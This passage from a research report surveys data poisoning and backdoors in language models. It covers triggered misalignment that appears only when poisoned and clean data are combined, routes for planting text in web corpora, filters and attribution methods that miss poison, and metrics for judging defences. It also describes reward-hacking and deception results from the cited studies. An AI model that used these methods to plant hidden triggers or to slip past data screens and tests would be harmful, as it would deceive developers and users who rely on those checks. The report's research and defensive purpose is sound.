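Dubiński and colleagues looked for misalignment that such recovery might hide. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 good conversations. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, about ten times the ordinary rate. When the researchers instead trained on a mixture of the two kinds of data, with 20% insecure code, the rate under the Python prompt was 22.3%. Training in sequence rather than on a mixture may explain much of the difference. A model trained on a mixture can lower its loss by learning when to produce each kind of behaviour, but keeping the bad behaviour does not lower its loss in a later, clean stage.

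Other kinds of poison last longer. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) describes an attack on models that reason before they answer. The attack's success rate rose with the share of poisoned data, exceeding 80% when 2% of the data was poisoned. Further fine-tuning on clean data lowered it only from 81% to 80%. In the pretraining experiments, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The same training quickly stopped the model from reacting to phrases that merely resembled the trigger, which made the backdoor more precise and so harder to find by accident.

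### Poison that needs clean data

Clean data can also teach a model when to misbehave. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set of recipes. 20% were for seafood dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were for harmless dishes without seafood. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip. In their mixtures of clean data and insecure code, misalignment on some questions peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code.

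In those experiments, the bad data could cause misalignment by itself. Clarke and colleagues studied poison that had little or no effect alone. Their main experiment used subliminal learning:

1. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only responses that were plain lists of integers, so the poisoned examples contained no German.
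2. They had the same model, without the German instruction, continue lists for users with other names or no name. These were the clean examples.
3. They fine-tuned fresh copies of the model on the poisoned lists alone or on a mixture, then asked ordinary questions such as "What's your favorite color?"

A copy of the model trained on 5,000 poisoned lists never answered in German. When Clarke and colleagues added 100,000 clean lists to the same 5,000, the model answered in German 72.0% of the time when the user was Michael, and never for anyone else. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate was 0% when all the lists were clean, 58.7% when 30% were poisoned, and 0% when all were poisoned. In a second set of runs, the rate peaked at a slightly different share of poisoned lists and was lower at 30%, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

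Adding clean data also lengthens training, which might by itself have strengthened the effect. Clarke and colleagues therefore trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for 8,210 steps, as many as the largest mixture needed, and the rate of German answers stayed at 0%. Training on 100,000 different poisoned lists, with no clean ones, produced German answers at most 4.0% of the time. They also removed the names from all the prompts in nine versions of the experiment. The rate fell to 0% in all nine, including some that had reached rates above 90% with the names. The model learned to answer in German only when something in the prompt distinguished the poisoned examples from the clean ones.

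The effect isn't specific to subliminal learning. In a second experiment, 600 poisoned examples paired requests from Michael with outdated bird names from Audubon's book. The clean examples paired requests from James or Alice with names from the book that are still in use. In the third, the poisoned examples showed reward hacking under an inoculation prompt, and the clean examples were honest answers to similar tasks under an ordinary assistant prompt. In the fourth, a small image classifier learned from 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label "7". The clean examples were also digits from 0 to 4, but had no patch and were labeled correctly.

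| Experiment | Behaviour tested | Trigger present, poison alone | Trigger present, with clean data | Trigger absent, with clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| Bird names | 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% | at most 6.1% |
| Reward hacking | Misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
| Digits | 5, 6, 8 or 9 read as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% | at most 0.3% |

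The reward-hacking result is smaller than the others, but the model with the higher rate of misaligned answers had seen only 194 poisoned examples, while the other had seen 970. Clarke and colleagues kept the dataset at 970 examples and trained both models for the same number of steps. An untrained model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time under the same prompt.

The rates for bird names are probably too high, because the judge model was lenient. A person checked 220 answers from a second model, all of which the judge had counted as 19th-century, and found a coherent persona in only 55.5% of them. Many of the others contained old-fashioned fragments, which also appeared only when the user was Michael.

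In the digits experiment, training on the poisoned data alone made the classifier label 83.5% of ordinary digits from 0 to 4 as 7, which any test would reveal. Adding clean data removed that fault but also made the patch work on digits that the adversary had never poisoned.

### A regression with two features

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression. Suppose each poisoned list has two features: the task, with a size of 3, and the name Michael, with a size of 1. The task feature is larger because it includes the whole request and the format of the answer. Let t and m be the weights for the two features, and let the trait have a strength of 1 in the poisoned examples. The model then has to satisfy

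3t + m = 1

Many pairs of weights do this. Fine-tuning tends to change a model no more than necessary, so suppose it finds the pair with the smallest t² + m², which is t = 0.3 and m = 0.1. The task then accounts for 0.9 of the trait and the name for 0.1. When Michael asks an ordinary question, the prompt contains the name but no number task, so the trait has a strength of only 0.1, which may be too weak to change the language of the answer.

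A clean list has the task feature but neither the name nor the trait, so it adds a second condition:

3t = 0

Now t must be 0 and m must be 1, so the name accounts for all of the trait, and Michael gets an answer in German. Similarly, in the first section's model of product reviews, a sound complaint cancelled the poisoned review's effect on the complaint weight but not its effect on "zephyr".

With realistic amounts of data the shift is gradual. Clarke and colleagues give the share of the trait that the model attributes to the trigger as

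L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c express how strongly training resists attributing the trait to the task and to the trigger, measured in numbers of examples. For features of size 3 and 1, c is nine times a. If a is 100 and c is 900, the formula gives:

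| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Match (q) | Share attributed to the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | – | 0.10 |
| 100,000 | 0 | – | 0.10 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 0.84 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 1 | 0.10 |

The formula may also explain why the number of poisoned examples matters in some experiments and their share matters in others. Once matching clean data is plentiful, the last term almost disappears and L depends only on the number of poisoned examples. The pretraining experiments with 250 documents probably fit this case, since nearly all of the training text lacked the trigger. When the poison has no trigger, poisoned and clean examples push the same weight in opposite directions. If half of the examples show the trait, the best single prediction is about half the trait's full strength, so the share decides the outcome.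 This fits the results on health advice and those of Draganov and colleagues, although none of these experiments tested the explanation.

Measurements inside the model support the regression. An instruction to answer in German moves the model's internal state in a particular direction, and Clarke and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning moved it in that direction. The instruction itself moves the state by 736 units. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists alone moved it by 100 units for Michael and 51 for other names, too little to produce German answers. Training on 5,000 of those lists with 100,000 clean ones moved it by 600 units for Michael and hardly at all for other names. So the poisoned data affected the model when used alone, but only weakly and across all prompts.

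### Where the effect is absent

As the regression predicts, unrelated clean data has a much smaller effect. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the model never answered in German. General instruction data also did not bring out the bird-name persona. In the reward-hacking experiment, the misalignment rate was 15.7% with closely matched clean examples, 9.7% with general instructions and 6.0% with school maths problems. But matched data can still have an effect when it is mixed with unrelated data. Replacing half of the clean number lists with instruction data reduced the rate of German answers from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the answers.

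The effect also requires a minimum number of poisoned examples. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned ones had no effect, while 500 produced some German answers when averaged over three runs. Near this minimum, clean data had the usual diluting effect. Adding more clean lists to 500 poisoned ones lowered the rate of German answers once the average batch contained fewer than one poisoned example. A smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, learned the backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean data. The regression explains neither the Gemma result nor the role of batches.

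It doesn't explain the role of the optimiser either. The number lists produced the backdoor with AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight, but never with plain gradient descent on small batches. Developers normally train language models with adaptive optimisers, so the result with plain gradient descent offers them little reassurance.

Clarke and colleagues found no such effect with risky financial advice, which caused misalignment on its own. In that case, clean data without the trigger removed the misalignment from prompts without the trigger but not from prompts with it, as in the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues. It is also unclear how far the main result extends, because apart from the image classifier, the experiments used two small language models, usually trained only a small add-on to them, and did not include pretraining.

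### Consequences for filters, attribution and testing

A developer who receives fine-tuning data from a new supplier might train a model on that data alone and check its behaviour. The number-list experiment shows how this check can fail. The model would pass even if the test included the name Michael, and the backdoor would appear only after the developer combined the data with similar lists from elsewhere. A better check would mix the suspect data with clean examples of the same task before training, though the developer would still have to guess which features might act as triggers.

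Filtering has a related problem, because the clean examples that complete the backdoor have nothing wrong with them. A filter would have to find the poisoned ones, and if it removed 90% of the 5,000 poisoned lists, the remaining 500 could still produce the backdoor in some runs. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features that reveal a source, such as a distinctive template, before combining data. They have not tested this as a defence, and it conflicts with labelling sources so that a model can learn which to trust. A label that appears only on poisoned examples could keep those examples from affecting responses to ordinary prompts, but it could also become a trigger.

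Attribution is ambiguous when an effect needs two groups of examples. Removing the 5,000 poisoned lists and retraining would lower the rate of German answers from 72% to 0%, but so would removing the 100,000 clean lists, so each group appears responsible for all 72 percentage points. The Shapley value, a standard rule for dividing a joint result, averages each group's contribution over every order of adding the groups. Here it would be 36 points for each, so the developer couldn't use it to decide which group to delete. Influence functions may do better if the developer computes them on a model trained on the whole mixture, because the Hessian then includes the clean examples. Scores computed on the poisoned examples alone would not capture the interaction.

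Training examples that each look acceptable can also cause harm without any adversary. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four models on advice that was appropriate in its own setting, such as selecting farm animals by sex for breeding. The models then applied the same reasoning to people. The share of misaligned answers to questions about gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%.

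In a similar test, the models learned to recommend sharing research data and then gave bad advice about private data. Adding general safety examples did not reliably help, even when they outnumbered the data-sharing examples four to one, but adding good answers about privacy did. Matched clean data fixed the problem here but completed the backdoor in the experiments by Clarke and colleagues, probably because of what the clean data covered. The privacy examples showed the right behaviour in the situation where the harm occurred, while the clean number lists showed it only for users other than Michael.

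## Evidence from real training corpora and fine-tuning services

Nobody knows which examples in a real corpus are poisoned, but researchers can test how easily outside text gets into the corpus and whether removing suspect data improves models trained on the rest.

### How planted text reaches a web corpus

Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies most of the text in open pretraining corpora. Graf and colleagues estimated how much of it an outsider could reach by posting comments. They multiplied the share of pages with comment sections, the share of comments that survive when software extracts the text, and the share of those pages that pass the filters for Dolma 3, an open corpus:

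0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

That is about 0.13% of pages, or twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. An adversary would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus, which was enough for a backdoor in earlier pretraining experiments. The 0.13% estimate comes from simulations with one set of filters, and it may be too high if many sites block automated comments.

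Planted text can also lose much of its effect when a model is later fine-tuned on clean data. Graf and colleagues pretrained small models on data that included text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When this text made up 0.1% of the training tokens, a model with 1.3 billion weights preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a model trained without it. After the same clean fine-tuning, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%.

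Some opponents of generative AI already run tools that feed bad data to web crawlers. Poison Fountain serves text and code with deliberate errors, and Nepenthes traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Anti-AI in the Wild* that Common Crawl had stored 564 distinct documents from three such sites in the first half of 2026, only 14 of them from Poison Fountain. They also searched more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a released pretraining corpus, and found one Nepenthes page. These counts cover only sites that Reddit users disclosed, so they are minimums.

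The filters did little to separate correct code from incorrect code. In a sample of Poison Fountain's code, 66.5% of the documents contained errors such as broken logic, yet 93.6% of its code passed a public code filter, compared with 95.0% of ordinary GitHub code. Between 0.1% and 50.8% of its text passed, depending on which of three sets of filters was used, none of which removed text for being wrong. Language models were also unreliable substitutes for human checkers. Six models scored between 0.16 and 0.57 for agreement with human judgements about errors, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

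Zhang and colleagues did not train any models on this material. However, Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite a case in which a security researcher reportedly weakened DeepSeek R1's safeguards through text in public code repositories.

### Medical misinformation in a standard corpus

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on the Pile, a widely used pretraining corpus, by adding false medical articles written by AI. According to NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team works, corrupting 0.001% of the training data significantly raised the risk of medically harmful answers.

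Standard medical benchmarks did not detect the poisoned models. This is plausible because a benchmark spreads its questions over many topics, while an adversary can concentrate on a few. The study used simulated poison in a real corpus, so the result shows that such an attack could work, not that anyone has carried one out.

The team also built a defence that checks a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of known relationships between medical concepts. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content. That figure doesn't count correct answers that the check wrongly flags. The defence leaves the model unchanged, so it limits the damage from adversarial data but doesn't stop the model from learning from it.

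### Filtering data that developers actually used

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) studied an accidental flaw in OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developers released its training data and several intermediate versions. During one stage of training, called direct preference optimisation, the model became much more likely to comply with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit. This stage trains the model to favour an accepted answer over a rejected one for each prompt.

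Xiao and Aranguri traced the behaviour as follows:

1. They collected prompts that the model refused before this stage and answered after it. They averaged the difference between the internal representations of the two responses, which gave a direction for the behaviour.
2. For each of the 378,000 training pairs, they calculated the difference between the representations of the accepted and rejected answers.
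3. They ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched the direction from the first step.

In many of the top-ranked pairs, the accepted answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Removing the top 30,000 pairs and retraining cut the rate of harmful answers by 63%, without lowering scores in maths or instruction following. Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs cut the rate by 78%, but slightly lowered the maths score.

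Twenty language models had written the answers in the training data. Removing the data from the four worst models cut the rate of harmful responses by 84% without reducing maths performance. The amounts of data removed may have differed, but the result is a good reason to record where each example came from.

Rosser and Lee (2026), in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, had much less success with OLMo 3. They fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of its real fine-tuning data, and tried to remove seven behaviours, including political lean, bold formatting and refusal. For each behaviour, they removed the 10% or 25% of examples that an attribution method ranked highest, then retrained. Refusal was the only behaviour for which this clearly worked better than removing examples at random.

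About 0.2% of the training examples combined "valid" with a word such as "feelings". Removing 10% of the data to target the model's habit of telling users "your feelings are valid" did not make the habit less frequent. A model trained only on coding problems also picked up most of the seven behaviours. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model learned an assistant character during earlier training, and that almost any fine-tuning on conversations brings it out. If so, no small group of fine-tuning examples is responsible for the behaviours.

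The experiment was small, and one of its starting measurements is in doubt. Rosser and Lee reported a score of 29% before fine-tuning, but a reader who tried to reproduce it got 69%, possibly because the reader used different questions.

The same methods did better when the bad data was planted. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations and removed half of the mixture:

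| How they chose the 6,000 examples to remove | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC influence scores | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Changes in internal representations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Classifier on internal representations | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0% |

The clearest successes of filtering on real data, including SafeTulu's lower jailbreak rates, all concern whether a model refuses harmful requests. It is much less certain that filtering can remove other traits, so a developer who saw only this table would probably expect too much from filtering real data.

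### Predicting misalignment before training

Attribution usually starts from a model that already misbehaves. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, instead tried to predict misbehaviour from the fine-tuning data. Each question in their benchmark asks how likely fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset is to make one kind of misbehaviour, such as deception or sycophancy, more common. The benchmark has over 5,000 questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour. Ten of the datasets target a particular failure and six are harmless. The other 16 use two real collections of fine-tuning data, UltraChat and Dolci, with bad examples making up between 0% and 50% of each dataset.

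To establish the outcomes that forecasters had to predict, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions for each kind of misbehaviour. They counted a failure if a model chose the misaligned option significantly more often than before fine-tuning, and if the increase was larger than harmless fine-tuning would explain. They kept the five most capable models and some of the datasets out of the forecasters' training and used them for testing. About 22% of these test cases were failures.

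Frontier models did poorly when asked directly, with AUCs between 0.48, about the level of guessing, and 0.65. Models asked to predict their own behaviour scored 0.448. Chen and colleagues' own forecaster reached 0.801 by combining four signals:

- The base rate, α, is how often this kind of misbehaviour appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs.
- The data-corruption score, γ, comes from reading the dataset. A language model samples and searches the examples and writes a short report on any corrupting patterns. A second step scores how coherently those patterns push towards this kind of misbehaviour.
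- The broad-spillover score, B, is the dataset's highest corruption score for any kind of misbehaviour. It allows for emergent misalignment.
- The model's susceptibility, b, is how often it chooses the misaligned options before fine-tuning.

Logistic regression turns the signals into a probability:

P(failure) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁α + w₂γ + w₃B + w₄b))

Chen and colleagues fitted the weights w to the results for the 12 weaker models. Of the two scores that come from reading the data, the formula relies almost entirely on broad spillover. The forecaster may therefore be better at recognising a broadly harmful dataset than at predicting which failure it will cause.

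On a test set with equal numbers of failures and non-failures, the forecaster was right 69.7% of the time. If it is equally accurate on both, and 220 of 1,000 new cases are failures, it would correctly flag about 153 failures and wrongly flag about 236 non-failures, so only 39% of its warnings would be right. The forecaster is therefore useful for deciding which datasets to test more carefully, but not for approving or rejecting them.

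Chen and colleagues also used the signals to filter 1,000 UltraChat examples that had already passed OpenAI's fine-tuning filter. A language model read each example along with the forecast and removed those it judged harmful. Of the four approaches they compared, this one added the least misalignment on the multiple-choice tests for all four models, with one tie. The results were mixed when compared with removing the same number of examples at random.

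Filtering the data showed little advantage in an open-ended audit. Chen and colleagues tested versions of GPT-4.1 with Petri, an automated tool that probes a model in long conversations. The model's misalignment score rose by 0.09 after training on the filtered data and by 0.13 after training on all of it, with overlapping margins of error. One possible reason is that the forecaster learned from multiple-choice results, which may not carry over to conversation. The multiple-choice questions would also miss most backdoors.

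### What fine-tuning services check

Microsoft described two checks in a March 2025 version of its documentation for fine-tuning on Azure, its cloud platform. The service first screens the training data and fails the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity level. The customer gets a list of the categories involved, which in the sample message are hate and fairness, self-harm, and violence. After training, the service tests the model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it.

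Customers' posts on OpenAI's forum describe similar checks. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, a customer quotes a message saying that a training file had "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies", and complains that nothing shows which ones. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another customer reports that a model failed OpenAI's safety tests, although an earlier model trained with the same data and settings had passed. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this.

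A false claim about two drugs would not fit any of the categories in Microsoft's sample message. Anthropic researchers reported in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a small model misaligned.

### How much poison deployed models have absorbed

No one appears to have publicly measured how much poisoned data any deployed model has absorbed, though no systematic search has confirmed this. The closest studies test whether models have memorised propaganda.

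*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, reports that Common Crawl held about 40,000 English pages from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, by November 2025. A year earlier it had held 37 such pages. DFRLab could not test whether models had learned from these pages because the model it used, Llama 3.1 405B, had a training cut-off of December 2023.

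DFRLab did test older material by giving the model the start of an article and checking whether it continued with the original text. The model reproduced, almost word for word, an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But the model reproduced nothing from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian influence operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. The number of archived pages is a poor guide to what a model memorises. The test can also miss some learning, because a model may learn a claim without memorising its wording.

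Waight, Yang and colleagues (*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, 2026) came closer to measuring what models absorb from their training data. They found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training corpus, closely matched text from Chinese state media. Given the first half of distinctive state-media phrases, commercial models completed 3% to 10% of them, at least as often as they completed phrases from ordinary web text. Messing, a co-author, later found much higher completion rates in newer models.

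To test whether state media changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues gave Llama 2 13B extra pretraining on it. After 6,400 documents, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons. They could not run the equivalent test on commercial models because it would require versions trained without state media. State media is not necessarily poison, because its authors may have been writing only for human readers.

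## What a measure of differential learning would need

Researchers who plant poisoned examples know which examples are poisoned, but they measure the outcome in different ways. Some count the examples a filter catches, and others count successful attacks. Neither count measures how much a model learned from the sound data compared with the poisoned data, so it is hard to say whether, for example, inoculation prompting is more selective than filtering.

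### Where existing measures fall short

Filter accuracy gives every example equal weight, but some examples change a model much more than others. A filter that catches 90% of the poisoned examples may prevent far less than 90% of the harm, because the remaining 10% can be enough to create a backdoor. In their work on forecasting misalignment, Chen and colleagues built a labelled mixture of harmless answers, sycophantic business advice and deliberately poor coding help. A classifier removed the bad examples more accurately when it was also given the forecasts. But filtering real data this way had no clear benefit in their open-ended audit.

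Attack success rates don't show whether a model learned from the clean data. In tests by Abad and colleagues on CIFAR-100, a defence called AIBD kept attack success close to zero when at most 1% of the images were poisoned, but the defended models classified only about 3% of clean images correctly, where guessing would get 1%. A model that can hardly recognise anything may ignore the trigger without having learned selectively. Another defence, BadExpert, kept clean accuracy above 80%, but attacks still succeeded 67% to 99% of the time. Many papers omit figures needed to detect these problems. Papers reported attack success rates for about 65% of the defences published at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences, but clean accuracy for only 48% and 39%.

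Training loss measures how well a model fits a text, which can differ from how much the model later uses that text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found almost identical losses for definitions from reliable and unreliable sources, although the model later relied more on the definitions from reliable sources.

A single misalignment rate can hide which behaviours changed. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) introduced EMERGE, a benchmark that measures eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and compared the results with the rate of misaligned answers to eight questions that many studies use. The single rate correlated well with the average change (0.84). But two fine-tuned models with identical rates typically differed by 0.28 on the behaviour where they were furthest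 apart, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible increase. After training on insecure code, the average rate on the eight questions was 0.00 although discrimination had risen by 0.18, so a researcher who used only those questions would have concluded that there was no harm to prevent.

### Two numbers

The measure below is this report's own proposal, not an established standard. Researchers would take one model and train it twice on the same mixture of sound and poisoned data, once in the ordinary way and once with the method under test. They would measure a skill that the sound data teaches and a harm that the poisoned data teaches, both before and after training. They would then report two numbers:

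benefit retained = skill gained with the method / skill gained with ordinary training

harm prevented = 1 − (harm gained with the method / harm gained with ordinary training)

Suppose that ordinary training raises a skill score from 50 to 70 and the rate of harmful answers from 5% to 45%, increases of 20 and 40 points. With the method, the skill score rises to 66 and the harmful rate to 9%, increases of 16 and 4 points. The benefit retained is 16/20, or 0.8, and the harm prevented is 1 − 4/40, or 0.9.

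It is tempting to combine the two into one ratio, such as skill gained per point of harm. The table shows why this would be a mistake:

| Training | Skill gained | Harm gained | Skill per point of harm | Benefit retained | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20 | 40 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| With the method | 16 | 4 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Almost no learning | 0.2 | 0.01 | 20 | 0.01 | almost 1 |
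| No learning | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 | 1 |

A model that learned almost nothing looks five times as good as the useful method when judged by the single ratio, but the two numbers make the model's failure obvious.

The two numbers also help to separate selective learning from slow learning. If a method slows all learning equally, they add up to 1. A method that halves everything the model learns, for instance, scores 0.5 on both. The method in the earlier example scores 1.7 in total, well above that. But models rarely learn everything at the same rate. A pretrained model may learn most of a skill before it learns a backdoor, in which case stopping early would look selective. Researchers should therefore also test ordinary training with fewer steps, and with a random subset of the data. In the experiments on SEAL, fine-tuning on a random fifth of the data was as safe as fine-tuning on the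 fifth that SEAL chose.

The harm-prevented figure means little when ordinary training does hardly any harm. For example, Kowal and colleagues' filter scores well on volunteer-written conversations, with a benefit retained of 1 and a harm prevented of 0.83, but it prevented a rise of only 1.5 points in an evil score that runs from 0 to 100. Researchers should publish the raw changes next to the two figures.

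Either number can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. The benefit retained can exceed 1 if the poison damages the skill, because a good method may then improve the skill more than ordinary training does. The harm prevented is negative if a method makes the harm worse.

### A four-way comparison

Training on a mixture doesn't show how much harm came from each part of it. For that, researchers need to compare a model trained on neither dataset, one trained on the sound data only, one trained on the poisoned data only, and one trained on both. The reward-hacking experiment by Clarke and colleagues provides all four figures. These are the rates of misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt:

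| Training data | Misaligned answers | Rise from the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4.3% | – |
| Clean only | 5.4% | 1.1 points |
| Poisoned only | 6.7% | 2.4 points |
| Both | 15.7% | 11.4 points |

If the two effects simply added up, training on both would give a rate of 4.3 + 1.1 + 2.4, or 7.8%. The interaction is the difference between the actual rate and that sum:

interaction = both − clean only − poisoned only + neither = 15.7 − 5.4 − 6.7 + 4.3 = 7.9 points

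More than two-thirds of the rise therefore appeared only when the two kinds of data were combined. A researcher who tested the poisoned data alone would have found a rise of 2.4 points and might have decided that no defence against it was needed.

The figure of 7.9 is approximate. Clarke and colleagues reported each model at the worst of five points during training, which raised the rates a little. The mixture also contained only a fifth as many poisoned examples as the poisoned-only dataset. A stricter design would use the same poisoned examples in both and check that extra training steps don't explain the difference. Their experiment with number lists came closer to this design, and the interaction in that experiment was the full 72 points.

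An interaction can also result from a threshold. Suppose a model misbehaves only when some internal quantity exceeds 10, and each dataset raises it by 6. Neither dataset alone makes the model misbehave, but both together do, even though their internal effects just add up. Measurements inside the model can help rule this out. In the number-list experiment, the clean examples greatly increased the model's internal shift towards German, so a threshold is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

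The model trained only on clean data also shows what a perfect filter could achieve. Clean data can do some harm itself, and removing every poisoned example would leave that harm in place. In the table, a perfect filter would leave 1.1 points of the 11.4-point rise, so its harm-prevented score would be 0.90. A method that scores 0.85 is therefore close to the best that filtering could do.

Researchers should also run the method on the clean dataset, to find out how much accuracy it loses when there is no attack. Abad and colleagues recommend this, and they found that most papers on backdoor defences don't discuss it. In their tests on unpoisoned CIFAR-100 images, models defended with Metasift had a clean accuracy of only 12.6%. On the larger ImageNet-1K, Metasift was the only method that worked well, with a clean accuracy of roughly 66% to 80%. The loss measured on one dataset is therefore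 a poor guide to how the method will perform on others.

### When a change is large enough to count

Ordinary fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour slightly in many ways, so researchers need a rule for deciding which increases in harm are real. Chen and colleagues counted an increase as real only if it passed two tests.

The first requirement is statistical significance. Each model answered the same 200 questions before and after fine-tuning, 20 times each. The test compares the results question by question because some questions draw bad answers even from the original model. But with this much data, a rise of only half a percentage point in the rate of bad answers can be statistically significant.

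The second gate therefore requires a minimum size. They fine-tuned each model on six harmless datasets, in subjects such as astronomy and law, and measured how far each kind of misbehaviour drifted. The rise then had to exceed

average drift + K × standard deviation of the drift

They chose K separately for each model so that harmless datasets would rarely exceed the limit. For example, if the average drift is 0.3 points, the standard deviation is 0.4 and K is 3, the rise has to exceed 1.5 points. The same rule would suit the two-number measure. If ordinary training doesn't cause enough harm to pass both gates, the harm-prevented figure isn't meaningful.

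The first gate compares questions, so it can't show whether a second training run would give the same result. That requires several runs with different random seeds. In one test by Clarke and colleagues, three models trained on the same mixture of 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists answered in German at peak rates of 30%, 0% and 0%, so the average of 10% matches none of them. Abad and colleagues repeated one attack ten times against each defence and found that clean accuracy was mostly stable, while attack success varied widely for more than half of the defences. Researchers should report the worst run as well as the average, since a developer who trains a model once could get the worst result. EMERGE used only one run for each combination of model and dataset, and Domingues and colleagues acknowledge that their margins of error don't cover variation between runs.

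### Matched examples and a range of doses

The sound and poisoned examples should be equally difficult and have the same form. Otherwise, a method may appear to reject poison when it is rejecting long answers, unusual words or anything hard to learn. For 12 of their 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues trained a second model on the same prompts with good answers, using the same settings and random seed. These control models showed almost no increase in misbehaviour, so the bad answers caused it, rather than the prompts or the fine-tuning itself.

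A stronger test swaps which claim the trusted set supports. Suppose researchers make up two drugs and write equally plausible documents, some saying the combination is safe and others saying it is unsafe. The trusted set supports "safe" in half the runs and "unsafe" in the other half. A method that uses the trusted set should reject the "unsafe" documents in the first case and the "safe" documents in the second. If it rejects the "unsafe" documents every time, it is responding to their content or wording rather than to the trusted set.

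Researchers also need to vary the amount of poison, because the harm doesn't always rise steadily with it. Dubiński and colleagues found peaks in harm at intermediate shares of insecure code, and they confirmed that these were too large to be noise by training six models at each of three shares. A test of a single amount could land on a peak or a trough. Researchers should vary the number and the share of poisoned examples separately, since each can matter in different circumstances.

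Training settings can also change the effect of a dose. With 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones, Clarke and colleagues saw no German answers in any run with batches of 16, 32 or 64 examples. With batches of 256, the peak rates of German answers were 24%, 2% and 24%. A method that changes the batch size might therefore seem to prevent a backdoor when that change alone would have prevented it in ordinary training. Comparing the method with ordinary training is fair only if both use the same settings or researchers have tuned both equally well.

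### Tests with triggers and on distant topics

The experiments on conditional misalignment showed that a model can pass ordinary tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the poisoned data. General benchmarks may not reveal this either. The GPT-4o model that Dubiński and colleagues trained on poisonous seafood recipes did as well as the original on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness.

Researchers should therefore calculate harm prevented separately for prompts with and without likely triggers. If they know the trigger, they should also test similar prompts, since Clarke and colleagues found that a prompt that only resembled the inoculation prompt raised misalignment to 9.5%, compared with 5.0% for an untrained model. If they don't know the trigger, they can start with anything that distinguishes one part of the training data, such as a name, topic, format or system prompt.

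The original model needs to be tested on the same prompts, because a prompt can change behaviour without any poison. In an experiment on a preference for owls, the original model's answers already depended on the name in the prompt. Clarke and colleagues therefore subtracted the rise in owl preference for other names from the rise for the trigger name. The difference was 0.4 points with the poisoned lists alone and 49.8 points with 100,000 clean lists added.

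Tests also need to cover topics far from the training data. A model trained on bad medical advice will probably give more of it, but that doesn't show whether its character has changed. For EMERGE, Domingues and colleagues sorted 3,202 test items into 15 subject areas and left out any that matched the fine-tuning data, such as requests for malware when the model had been trained on insecure code. Researchers should also report results on topics close to the training data, but separately, because a method can prevent the broader harm without removing the behavior the model was trained on. Inoculation prompting did this with models that still wrote insecure code.

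EMERGE measures each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse:

(rate after fine-tuning − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

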